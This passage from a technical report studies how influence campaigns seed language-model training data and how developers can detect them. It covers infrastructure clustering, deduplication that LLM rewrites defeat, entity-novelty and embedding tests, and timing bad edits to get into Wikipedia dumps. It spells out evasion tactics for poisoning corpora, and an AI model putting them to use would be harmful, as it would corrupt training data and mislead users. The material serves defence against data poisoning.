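
Requiring a cluster of flagged sites helps much more. Suppose that rare shared values sort sites into groups of ten, that 1 group in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and that reviewers see a group only if the classifier flags at least five of its sites. A campaign group averages nine flagged sites and almost always qualifies. Legitimate groups average 0.2, and if the errors are independent, fewer than one in a million will reach five.

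The errors probably aren't independent, however. Ten sites with one owner tend to have the same hosting company, certificate and template, and these are exactly what the classifier looks at. If it is wrong about one of them, it is likely to be wrong about the rest. The benefit depends heavily on how often this happens:

| Errors on legitimate groups | Legitimate groups flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
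| Independent for each site | Less than 1 in a million | Over 99.9% |
| Usually independent, but 1 group in 500 is flagged as a whole | 0.2% | 33% |
| Always the same for all ten sites | 2% | 5% |

The developer can move toward the top row by using one kind of evidence to form the groups and another to judge them. For instance, it could link sites by their account numbers, then use a sample of their articles to judge whether the group is suspicious. The cluster rule misses any campaign with fewer than five sites, as well as larger campaigns that keep their sites well separated.

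Hounsel and colleagues also found that a feature based on Google Analytics IDs did not make their classifier more accurate. This hints at why account numbers belong in the linking step, since an ID reveals little about a site until it appears on another one.

### Legitimate groups that look the same

Local newspapers with the same owner are the most obvious false positives. They often share a template, a server and an advertising account, and they may publish many of the same articles within minutes of each other. Hounsel and colleagues found that genuine news sites in their dataset often had more domains on their certificates than disinformation sites did, because news companies commonly put all their subsidiaries on one certificate.

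Many other groups of sites share rare values for innocent reasons. A web design agency may reuse its own template for every customer, a charity may run one site per country, and a city may host separate sites for its schools and libraries. Infrastructure can show that the same people manage these sites, but a reviewer has to judge whether they are deceiving anyone.

One useful test is whether the sites disclose who owns them. A newspaper chain normally names itself on its sites, but TigerWeb, which puts its logo on its commercial work, no longer puts it on any Pravda site. Small publishers may hide their names for safety, however, and a campaign can invent an owner, so the reviewer should look for evidence outside the sites, such as a company register or staff with a record of earlier work.

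Reviewers should also read pages from across the cluster. Many of the older Pravda sites mostly carried local news about sports, festivals and official events, with political material mixed in. Someone who saw only a few pages from one of these sites could easily clear it, but it would look more suspicious beside the rest of the network. Removing the whole cluster would still mean losing the harmless articles, which is a real loss.

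### What it costs to keep sites apart

A seeder can defeat clustering by giving each site its own infrastructure. The cost varies a lot between signals.

| Signal | What separation costs the seeder |
|---|---|
| Page template | Little, since changing a site's theme is easy |
| IP address and certificate | Little on services that many unrelated sites share |
| Advertising and visitor-counting accounts | More accounts to manage, or the loss of income and statistics |
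| Registration date and domain age | Advance planning, or the price of established domains |
| Domain name | Some credibility, if the name no longer sounds like a news outlet |

Hounsel and colleagues argue that many of their most important features are difficult or costly to evade. That seems right for domain age but too optimistic for hosting and certificates, because so many sites now use Cloudflare or shared platforms. Language models have probably also made templates a weaker signal, since they can write new page code for each site at almost no cost.

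A seeder's larger burden is keeping its sites separate for as long as they exist. If an operator has 200 sites, one reused account can connect them. The TigerWeb email address was still useful evidence about ten years after it appeared. Running fewer sites reduces this risk, but each site then has to publish more, which makes a limit on how much text the corpus takes from one host more effective.

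Clustering is therefore most useful against operators who publish in bulk and take little care to hide it, as the Pravda network does. It offers much less protection against a campaign that builds one convincing institution.

### Fronts that leave no cluster

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns of this more careful kind. The Russian one, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a fake research organization named the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation, and much of what it published was their original work.

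The operators of the Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications, rather than relying on a website of their own. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. The outlets have genuine owners and separate infrastructure, so their hosting would not connect the articles. Comparing author names across outlets might have revealed the link, because the same seven names kept appearing.

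According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI judged that efforts to place stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. For a training corpus, the outlets' reputation matters more than their audience, since a page on a trusted host is likely to get a higher weight.

OpenAI could read what the operators typed into ChatGPT, including reports to their superiors, which a developer examining a crawl can't do. A company that finds a front this way can share the names and domains with other developers, who would otherwise see only what looks like an ordinary research center or byline.

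An AI-generated news site can also stand alone. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* examined Acutus, an anonymous site that had published 94 articles in under four months, some of them attacking critics of the AI industry. An AI text detector classified 69 percent of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly AI-generated. Stronger evidence came from the site's code, where a script sent to every visitor contained the editing interface, including a button for generating a story draft. A public data feed also recorded how each article had been made. In the median case, someone published the article ten seconds after resolving the last problem found by the automated review. Model Republic suspects that a political group linked to OpenAI funds the site.

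A crawler that saves only HTML would have missed the script and the data feed. It might have missed articles too, because the homepage loads its stories by script. But Acutus invites other publishers to reprint its work for free, so its text could still reach a corpus through hosts with no technical connection to Acutus.

Some fronts are easier to detect from their text than from their infrastructure. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose website dated from February 2025. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. There was only one website, so there was no cluster to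 find, but a developer could have found many of the originals by comparing the articles with the rest of the corpus.

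## Finding one narrative repeated in many wordings

A campaign can give every site its own server, template and accounts and still publish the same story on all of them. A developer can catch this by comparing the documents themselves. Most pipelines already remove near-duplicates, but that step detects only shared wording, and a language model can reword an article in seconds. Documents that tell the same story, however it is worded, form a narrative cluster. To find one, the developer has to compare the names the documents mention or the meaning of their passages.

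### How deduplication finds copies

Deduplication software breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, typically, five words. It then measures how alike two documents are by their Jaccard similarity:

s = number of shingles in both documents / number of shingles in either document

Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word article alters five of its 496 five-word shingles, so s is 491/501, or 0.98. Changes spread throughout the article alter far more shingles, so s falls quickly even if most words stay the same.

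Nobody can compare every pair of documents in a large corpus, since 2 billion pages make about 2 billion billion pairs. MinHash avoids this. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every shingle found in either of two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the documents' smallest numbers match only if that shingle is in both. The probability of a match is therefore s. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.

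The software then cuts the signature into b bands of r numbers each and looks for documents that agree on every number in at least one band. Two documents agree on a given band with probability s^r, so the probability that they match is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb used 14 bands of 8 hashes each, while RefinedWeb, another open corpus, used 450 bands of 20.

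| Similarity s | Match with 14 bands of 8 | Match with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | About 1 in 11 billion | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.81 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | Practically 100% |

RefinedWeb's settings give a sharper cutoff but need 9,000 hash values, about 80 times as many. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), an influential early study, used the same number.

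Some developers check the matches afterward. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses FineWeb's bands, confirms that the estimated similarity is at least 0.8, and joins the remaining pairs into clusters. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one document into the other, then removes the document from the lower-ranked source. These checks reduce false matches, but they can't catch a reworded copy, because the initial matching never selects it.

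### What rewriting does to the detector

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often news outlets carry each other's text and how much of that copying MinHash misses. They took 200,000 English articles by 6,877 outlets from CC-News, Common Crawl's news archive, and linked articles from different outlets if their similarity was at least about 0.6. They found that 18.9 percent of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only 28 percent of the archive and left out many of the near-copies.

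The team then made two new versions of each of 200 articles. One imitated the way newspapers edit agency reports, dropping the credit, the first line and the last 30 percent. The other was a rewrite by phi4, a small open model from Microsoft, which was told to keep every fact, name and number. The detector linked 92 percent of the edited reprints to their originals but none of the 200 rewrites. It also missed every rewrite by two other models.

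The median similarity was 0.81 for the reprints and 0.04 for phi4's rewrites. FineWeb's MinHash deduplication would match about 94 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.81 and practically none at 0.04. It would also miss translations, because they share almost no wording with the original.

Removing copies of a text but leaving its rewrites may protect the strongest models least. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a text and its translation would change a model's weights in training. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts, but in more capable models they were consistently more alike. Fifty translations of one story may therefore train a strong model much as fifty copies would. The experiment measured the direction of the weight changes and did not test what claims the models learned.

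### Comparing names instead of wording

A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones. Metales and colleagues turned this into a test. If E(x) is the set of named entities and quotations in report x, the novelty of a later report r compared with an earlier report o is

N = number of items in E(r) that are not in E(o) / number of items in E(r)

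If eight of the ten items in the later report are also in the earlier one, N is 0.2. The team treated a report as a copy when N was below 0.4, a threshold they fixed before running the test.

| Later report | Median novelty | Treated as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
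| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The novelty test separated rewrites by three models from 100 independent reports with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. TF-IDF, a decades-old measure that compares documents by their most distinctive words, reached 0.98, and the best embedding model, which compares meaning, reached 0.97. Neither differed significantly from the novelty test. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of a broader comparison set, the novelty test caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites, against 64 percent for TF-IDF and 75 percent for the best embedding model at that setting. However, that comparison set was noisy, and 21 of the 40 pairs the team checked by hand concerned different events.

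The 17 percent figure is a serious limitation. Journalists who work from an agency story or a press release usually add new names and numbers, so their articles look independent. Plain Jaccard similarity did better on these articles, with an AUC of 0.90 against about 0.6 for the entity tests, because some of the articles keep long passages of the source. A developer would therefore want to run both kinds of test.

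The novelty test also doesn't measure what a report says about the names in it, so a fact-check that repeats every name in a false article and adds few of its own would count as a copy. Because the test compares documents in pairs, a developer with a corpus of billions first has to find likely pairs, perhaps through an index of rare names.

### Treating a chain of copies as one source

Some pipelines might use a language model to judge whether a claim is believable enough to train on. Metales and colleagues found that copies of a report can fool such a judge. They showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. Phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims with one report and 90 percent with three identical reports. Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, went from 6 to 71 percent. Telling either model that the three reports came from one wire story made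 no significant difference. Given the same warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model from 2025, rejected every false claim but also rejected the true ones.

To fix this, the team grouped linked copies into a chain and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this on a simulated news stream, training a small model on the claims the judge accepted. In the most realistic version, they inserted made-up claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both the MinHash detector and the novelty test on them. The judge saw only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim.

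| Claims the judge accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprinted articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewritten articles | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

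The result for reprints is somewhat inflated, because the same MinHash detector had found those chains. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, because they depended entirely on the novelty test; MinHash linked none of the 10,260 reworded copies. Phi4 accepted slightly fewer true claims, but Llama 3.2 accepted 10 percentage points fewer, because repetition had been raising its acceptance of true claims as well as false ones.

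Grouping copies helped because it changed what the judge accepted. Reducing the number of copies in the training data made little difference by itself. In an earlier run without a judge, the small model absorbed 86 percent of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83 percent when it trained on one copy of each claim. However, the model reviewed accepted claims repeatedly, so a single mention probably had more effect than it would in ordinary pretraining.

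A simpler rule would accept any claim that appears in two separate chains. This fails because every copy the detector misses looks like a new source. If the detector independently catches each of ten copies with probability 0.92, it misses at least one with probability 1 − 0.92^10, or 57 percent, and publishing more copies raises that probability. The rule also rejects true stories that only one outlet has reported.

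The novelty test still worked against the rewriter that invented details, though less well. Inventing details also has a drawback for the seeder, because each version then contains made-up names or figures that the others don't support. Colluding sources remain an unsolved problem. They agree on a false claim and write about it separately, so there is no original to link them to, and grouping copies made no difference in the experiment. A campaign that generates each article from a common brief would be closer to this case than to rewriting.

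### Grouping passages by meaning

With embeddings, defenders can look for a shared story without looking for an original version of it. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, applied this to 4,076 news sites over 18 months. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings supplied most of the list, which included 1,003 unreliable sites, 1,012 of mixed reliability and 2,061 reliable ones. The procedure was:

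1. Crawl every site daily, which yielded 29 million articles.
2. Split the articles into 428 million passages of at most 100 words, because one article often covers several stories.
3. Embed each passage with a model tuned on news text.
4. Group the passages with DP-Means, an algorithm that starts a new cluster whenever a passage is too far from all existing ones. Nobody has to guess the number of stories in advance.
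5. Discard clusters in which one site supplied at least half of the passages, since these are mostly page headers and author biographies.
6. Use a second model to label each passage's stance toward the main people, places and things in its cluster as for, against or neutral.

The result was 146,212 stories. In a check of 30 clusters, 99.3 percent of the sampled passages belonged in the cluster the algorithm had assigned them to. That is high precision, but the check didn't measure how many passages about the same story ended up in other clusters. Step 5 would also discard a campaign that publishes mainly on one site, so a developer looking for seeded text should review clusters dominated by one site before dropping them.

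A story in this sense is broader than a claim. The team used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.50, and one of their example pairs at that level describes two different fatal Tesla crashes. The largest story on reliable sites, the US Republican primary, contained 62,911 articles. Reliable and unreliable sites shared 62.5 percent of all stories.

Stance helps divide such a cluster. Among articles on unreliable sites, 31.9 percent were against Ukraine, compared with 12.9 percent on reliable sites. A classifier that used only the sites' stances identified unreliable ones with an AUC of 0.889. But many independent writers hold the same opinions as a propaganda network, so a shared stance is weak evidence of coordination on its own.

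### Inferring who copies whom

Hanley and colleagues then used an algorithm called NETINF to estimate which sites pick up stories from which others. It treats each story as a cascade, a list of sites in the order in which they published it. It assumes that each site got the story from exactly one earlier site, and that a short delay between two sites makes a link between them more likely. Given a set of cascades C, NETINF looks for the network G, with a limited number of links, that maximizes

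P(C | G) ≈ Π over cascades c of [ max over trees T of Π over links (i, j) in T of P_c(i, j) ]

A tree is one possible route for the story through the network, and P_c(i, j) is the probability that site j got the story from site i. This probability shrinks as the delay between their reports grows. The algorithm starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the explanation of how the stories spread. Many sites report the same story on the same day, so it is hard to infer a link from one story, but easier when one site follows another through hundreds of stories.

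The team ran NETINF on 40,325 stories published mostly by unreliable and mixed-reliability sites, then divided the resulting network into communities. One community contained 338 sites that appeared to be local newspapers, with names like southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. They shared a registrar, and all belonged to Metric Media, a company that publishes algorithmically generated content and promotes right-wing views. Three other large communities were ordinary: 885 mainstream and tabloid sites, 492 local news sites and 334 international ones.

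This shows that timing across many stories can reveal a common operator, but the case was fairly easy. The Metric Media sites largely repeated the same text, so MinHash would probably have connected many of them too. They were also all on existing lists, so the method grouped known sites and did not discover new ones.

A NETINF link also doesn't prove that one site copied another. The average delay between a site and its supposed source was 38.4 days, and a site that returns to a subject after five weeks may have no particular source. The algorithm attributes a story to a site in the collection even if the story came from elsewhere, so it would misattribute much of what the Pravda network publishes, because the network takes material from Telegram channels.

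Quotation also causes errors. When the team mapped the spread of anti-vaccine stories, the reliable site that seemed most influenced was sciencebasedmedicine.org, a critic of anti-vaccine claims that often quotes them in its reporting. A developer who penalized sites for their position in this network would have penalized this site by mistake.

### What a whole crawl would take

Hanley and colleagues studied far fewer pages than a monthly crawl contains. Clustering took the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, and stance detection took another 15. They didn't report how long embedding took, but an earlier version of the system, described in *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023), embedded 25.3 million passages in 10 hours on one smaller GPU.

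A monthly Common Crawl release of 2 billion pages is 69 times as large as their collection. If web pages have as many passages as news articles, about 15 each, the work scales roughly as follows:

| Step | Measured | For 2 billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 25.3 million passages in 10 GPU-hours | About 500 GPU-days |
| Clustering, if the number of stories stays the same | 428 million passages in 12 GPU-days | About 830 GPU-days |
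| Clustering, if the number of stories also grows 69 times | The same | About 57,000 GPU-days |
| Stance detection | 96.3 million passage and keyword pairs in 15 GPU-days | About 1,000 GPU-days |

The range for clustering is wide because DP-Means compares each passage with the center of every cluster. A thousand GPUs would need less than a day at the low end and about two months at the high end. Approximate search, which compares a passage only with the most promising clusters, should keep the time well below two months. Developers who train the largest models can afford that much GPU time, but smaller ones may not.

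Embedding whole documents takes less compute, and developers already do it at this scale. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Meituan deduplicated 23.29 billion filtered English documents from twelve years of Common Crawl. MinHash reduced them to 7.97 billion, and a second stage using embeddings reduced them to 6.42 billion. The second stage found pages that share a template but differ in details, such as tax tables for different places, and repeated captures of pages that had changed slightly.

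The team's checks show why a single close match isn't enough reason to remove a document. GPT-4o classified 37.5 percent of pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more as non-duplicates, and 85 percent of pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. Technical documents cause many of these errors because they share much of their vocabulary. The team therefore required several matches before removing a document, which reduced the error rates to 28 and 44 percent. Those rates might be tolerable for shrinking a corpus, but they are too high for accusing a site of taking part in a campaign.

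To save compute, a developer could use document embeddings for the whole corpus and apply the full procedure only to subjects where seeding seems likely, such as elections, wars, named companies and topics with little genuine text. A data void is small by definition, so clustering every passage about it takes little compute.

### Wire copy, press releases and real news

Most groups of similar documents have nothing to do with a campaign. Metales and colleagues examined 150 of the near-copies that their detector had linked:

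| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | 40 |
| Other licensed or syndicated material | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| Detector error, from shared boilerplate | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the AI's labels, with close agreement. All 27 errors came from text such as login pages and report templates. Removing every line that appeared in at least 20 articles raised precision from 82 to 97 percent but also lost seven genuine matches.

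Precision here measures how many of the matched articles are really copies, not how many belong to a campaign. Suppose that 1 news article in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and that every campaign article has a near-copy at another outlet. If 18.9 percent of all articles have such a near-copy, only about 1 in 190 of those belongs to the campaign. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a searchable collection of 1.3 billion Common Crawl news articles, recommends the same search for identical text both to study coordinated operations and to trace legitimate syndication.

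Real events add to the confusion because they make independent outlets write about the same thing at once. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) suggests that predictable diplomatic events can set off bursts of similar posts, because channels prepare for them in advance. It also found that specialist vocabulary made posts in a defense forum on Reddit look alike without any coordination. The paper therefore judges clusters by timing, wording and meaning together. Several signals help to tell the cases apart:

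| Signal | Wire copy or press release | Real event | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and quotes | Mostly the same | New ones in many reports | Mostly the same, unless invented |
| Timing | Soon after the original | A burst around the event | A burst, or deliberately spread out |
| Stance | The same | Varies between outlets | Nearly always the same |
| Credit and ownership | Usually names an agency, owner or issuer | Separate, known owners | Often hidden or false |
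| Same sites together on other stories | Common among an agency's clients | Changes from event to event | Common |

None of these is decisive alone. Ownership is probably the most useful because it explains many innocent clusters. A developer can also check it against the shared infrastructure that links sites to an operator. Shared mistakes are useful too, because two independent reporters are unlikely to misspell the same name in the same way.

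Repetition over time helps to rule out breaking news as the reason sites publish matching text. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) found that major international outlets on Telegram seldom posted near-identical text at the same time, and mostly about breaking news when they did. A group of sites that publishes matching text simultaneously week after week, on unrelated subjects, needs another explanation, such as a shared agency, a shared owner or a campaign.

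Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested several of these signals against campaigns whose members they knew. They added 5 to 20 fictitious channels to real Telegram data from up to 195 channels about conflict in the Middle East. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts, which mixed ordinary news with a fictional narrative. The team scored each pair of channels by

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

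where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Without the division, large news channels outranked the campaigns simply because they published more. For example, two agencies with 10,000 posts each and 200 matches score 0.02, while two small channels with 100 posts each and 28 matches score 0.28.

Searching for identical text found copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance once each channel used its own wording. Comparing posting times worked when the channels posted within five minutes of each other but failed when they spread their posts over six hours. Multilingual embeddings found every campaign in which each channel repeated the narrative four times a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This is encouraging for detecting networks like Pravda, although their web articles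 are longer and more varied than Telegram posts.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel posted the narrative once a day, in vague terms and in its own style, on average fewer than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. A threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6 percent of the ordinary ones. It wrongly flagged about 30 percent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 29 percent of those that aggregate open-source intelligence, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A developer should therefore count false positives separately for each political or language community. Posting less often reduces a campaign's volume, but ten sites posting once a day still publish about 300 documents a month, which could be enough to dominate a data void.

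Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried a version in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well. These posts were so alike that the typical ordinary channel scored about 40 times higher than in the real data, and no detector could pick out the campaign. The real web is far more varied than one model's output, but Visokay and colleagues found that many web pages already contain AI text, so campaigns will probably become harder to distinguish by meaning alone.

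## Protecting Wikipedia and other pages that outsiders can edit

A campaign can add text to other people's websites instead of setting up its own. Text on a trusted site has no suspicious server or owner, and it benefits from the site's reputation. Source weighting then helps the seeder, because the model trains more often on text from sites the developer trusts. Wikipedia is the most important case, since almost anyone can edit it and developers trust it more than most other sources.

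### Wikipedia's weight in training

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, but developers often sample it far more than its size would suggest. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens (0.6 percent) in the dataset for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but made up 3 percent of the training mix.

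Some developers use Wikipedia again in the last stage of pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that test whether a model trained on a given text, reproduces the recipe for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2's developers prepared three data mixes for that stage. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 3.6 to 7.1 percent of the tokens in each, and the largest mix contained their full text four times. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, a small amount of text had the most effect at this stage.

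Wikipedia also influences how developers judge the rest of the web. Graf and colleagues note that quality classifiers typically learn from stand-ins for good text, such as resemblance to Wikipedia. A seeded page written like an encyclopedia article therefore has a good chance of passing wherever it appears. The classifier's score may also decide how often training repeats a page. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, in tests for Dolma 3 with 1-billion-parameter models, repeating the best pages more often worked better than a flat quality cutoff.

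### Bad edits that a dump preserves

About half of the bad edits that volunteers catch are undone within five minutes. But the Wikipedia text in training sets usually comes from dumps, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's owner, publishes for download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a bad edit made just before the dump process copies the article stays in that dump permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

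When the team studied English Wikipedia in 2022, the dumps began on known dates, took nearly a day and copied articles in a fixed order, so the team could predict when the process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Without editing anything themselves, they combined these predictions with revert times from 18 months of edits and estimated that well-timed edits would get into the dump for 6.5 percent of articles. This is lower than the share of reverts that took more than an hour, about 32 percent, because the estimate allows for edits that come too late and uses cautious bounds throughout.

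The 6.5 percent figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds. Nobody could edit that share of Wikipedia this way, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. The chance is not much higher than for a comment on a page with a comment section, about 4 percent by the HalfLife figures, but unlike a comment, a successful edit would carry Wikipedia's weight in training.

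Of the 35 other language editions that the team examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Training sets in other languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes:

- **Copy articles in random order over a longer period.** Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the process spread its copying randomly over 24 hours, a bad edit made at the start would be gone from about 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24) by the time the process reached them.
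- **Hold the dump back before release.** Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, and then apply any reverts that trusted editors had made in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

Neither fix is complete. A seeder could put a reverted edit back, and obscure articles have fewer people watching them.

The team told Wikimedia about the problem, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it before the paper came out. The dumps have since changed, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 Wikimedia stopped publishing the mid-month dump and introduced a new kind of export, which it describes as more stable. The public record of that work, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), mentions neither random order nor a delay for review. The old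 file of current articles, which many tools use, is still available.

The new files come from a stored table of every revision, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. If an export takes all articles as they stood at one moment, that moment could be even easier to predict than the old copying times. But the full history lets developers hold edits back themselves, without waiting for Wikimedia. They should check the data first, since Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists faults such as duplicate rows for the same revision.

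### How long to wait

A developer with the revision history could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff and take the revision of each article that was current at that moment.
2. Check what happened to it during a waiting period. If an established editor reverted it, use the version that editor restored.
3. Wait longer, or use an older revision, if the last edit looks risky or few people watch the article.
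4. Leave out new articles that no experienced editor has reviewed.
5. Compare sensitive articles with other language editions.
6. Discount passages that rest on citations to flagged domains.

It would be simpler to take the newest revision that stood unchanged for a week, but busy articles may not have one.

A longer waiting period catches more reverts but leaves articles more out of date. Suppose a campaign makes 1,000 bad edits just before the cutoff, and volunteers eventually revert all of them. Suppose also that each article receives a useful update every 30 days on average, at random times. The share of articles that miss at least one update is then 1 − e^(−T/30), where T is the wait in days. The middle column uses the revert times that Carlini and colleagues measured on English Wikipedia.

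| Waiting period | Bad edits left | Articles missing a useful update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 500 | 0.01% |
| 1 hour | 320 | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 100 | 3% |
| 7 days | Fewer than 100 | 21% |
| 30 days | Fewer still | 63% |

Waiting a day removes nine tenths of the bad edits and makes the text only slightly less current. The benefit of waiting longer is harder to judge without data on reverts that take more than a day, but the delay also matters less than the table suggests. Companies usually release models months after their training data ends, so users would hardly notice another week. Breaking news is an exception, because an article that changes every hour would be two dozen edits out of date after one day.

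The revert times cover only edits that somebody reverted. If volunteers never notice a fifth of the campaign's 1,000 edits, 280 remain after a day (the 200 unnoticed ones plus a tenth of the other 800), and no waiting period brings the number below 200.

### Signals about edits and editors

Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, supplies much of the data needed for steps 3 and 4. *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score for how likely editors are to revert a revision, a breaking-news flag, and counts of tags such as "citation needed". The service also marks new articles that Wikipedia is keeping out of search engines, which lasts until a volunteer reviews the article or 90 days pass. Other fields show whether administrators have restricted editing, how many people watch the article, and the last editor's experience and rights.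 In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, so several large AI companies already have a way to get this information.

The revert-risk score is too rough to use alone. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, the model gave an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics a 72 percent chance of being reverted. The editor had made 1,632 edits since October 2022 and described this one as an attempt to simplify a table cell. That sounds harmless, so a high score is better treated as a reason to wait before using an edit than to discard it.

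An editor's experience is also an imperfect guide to trust. *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven experienced users from mainland China in September 2021. Part of the foundation's concern was that outside groups could exploit or harm trusted insiders. A rule that accepts edits from senior accounts without further checks would make those accounts more valuable to a campaign.

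### Citations to the Pravda network

DFRLab and CheckFirst searched Wikipedia in early 2025 for links to the Pravda network. They found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian had 580 and English had 133. They argue that such citations let sanctioned outlets like RT reach readers indirectly.

They also describe the links as a strategic effort to shape the historical record, but the evidence for this is weak. Most links led to the network's older sites, especially crimea-news.com, and these sites have long carried ordinary local news. Many of the Russian pages were biographies or covered regional politics. Ukrainian pages with these links included lists of Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin campaign would have little reason to promote. Volunteers who needed a source for a local event probably added many of the links in good faith.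 According to the analysis site Re: Russia, someone probably inserted some of them deliberately, but the site doesn't identify any.

A sentence that cites a Pravda article matters more to a training corpus than the link itself, because the link doesn't bring the Pravda article into the corpus. A developer can find each such sentence and check whether an independent source also supports it. If none does, the developer can drop or downweight the sentence and keep the rest of the page.

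Someone still has to check how the text uses the source. DFRLab also examined 153 Community Notes (corrections that users of the social network X attach to posts) that linked to Pravda sites. Most cited the sites to debunk a claim, and about 110 offered counterevidence. An automatic penalty for the link would have mostly penalized those corrections.

A crude rule, such as dropping every page that links to a banned domain, could remove many sound pages from a training corpus. In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors agreed to ban Archive.today, a service that saves copies of web pages, after finding that it had manipulated some of its copies. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, around 400,000 pages contained more than 695,000 links to the service, and volunteers now have to replace the links gradually. A developer who applied the crude rule would have lost all of those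 pages, although most of the saved copies were presumably accurate.

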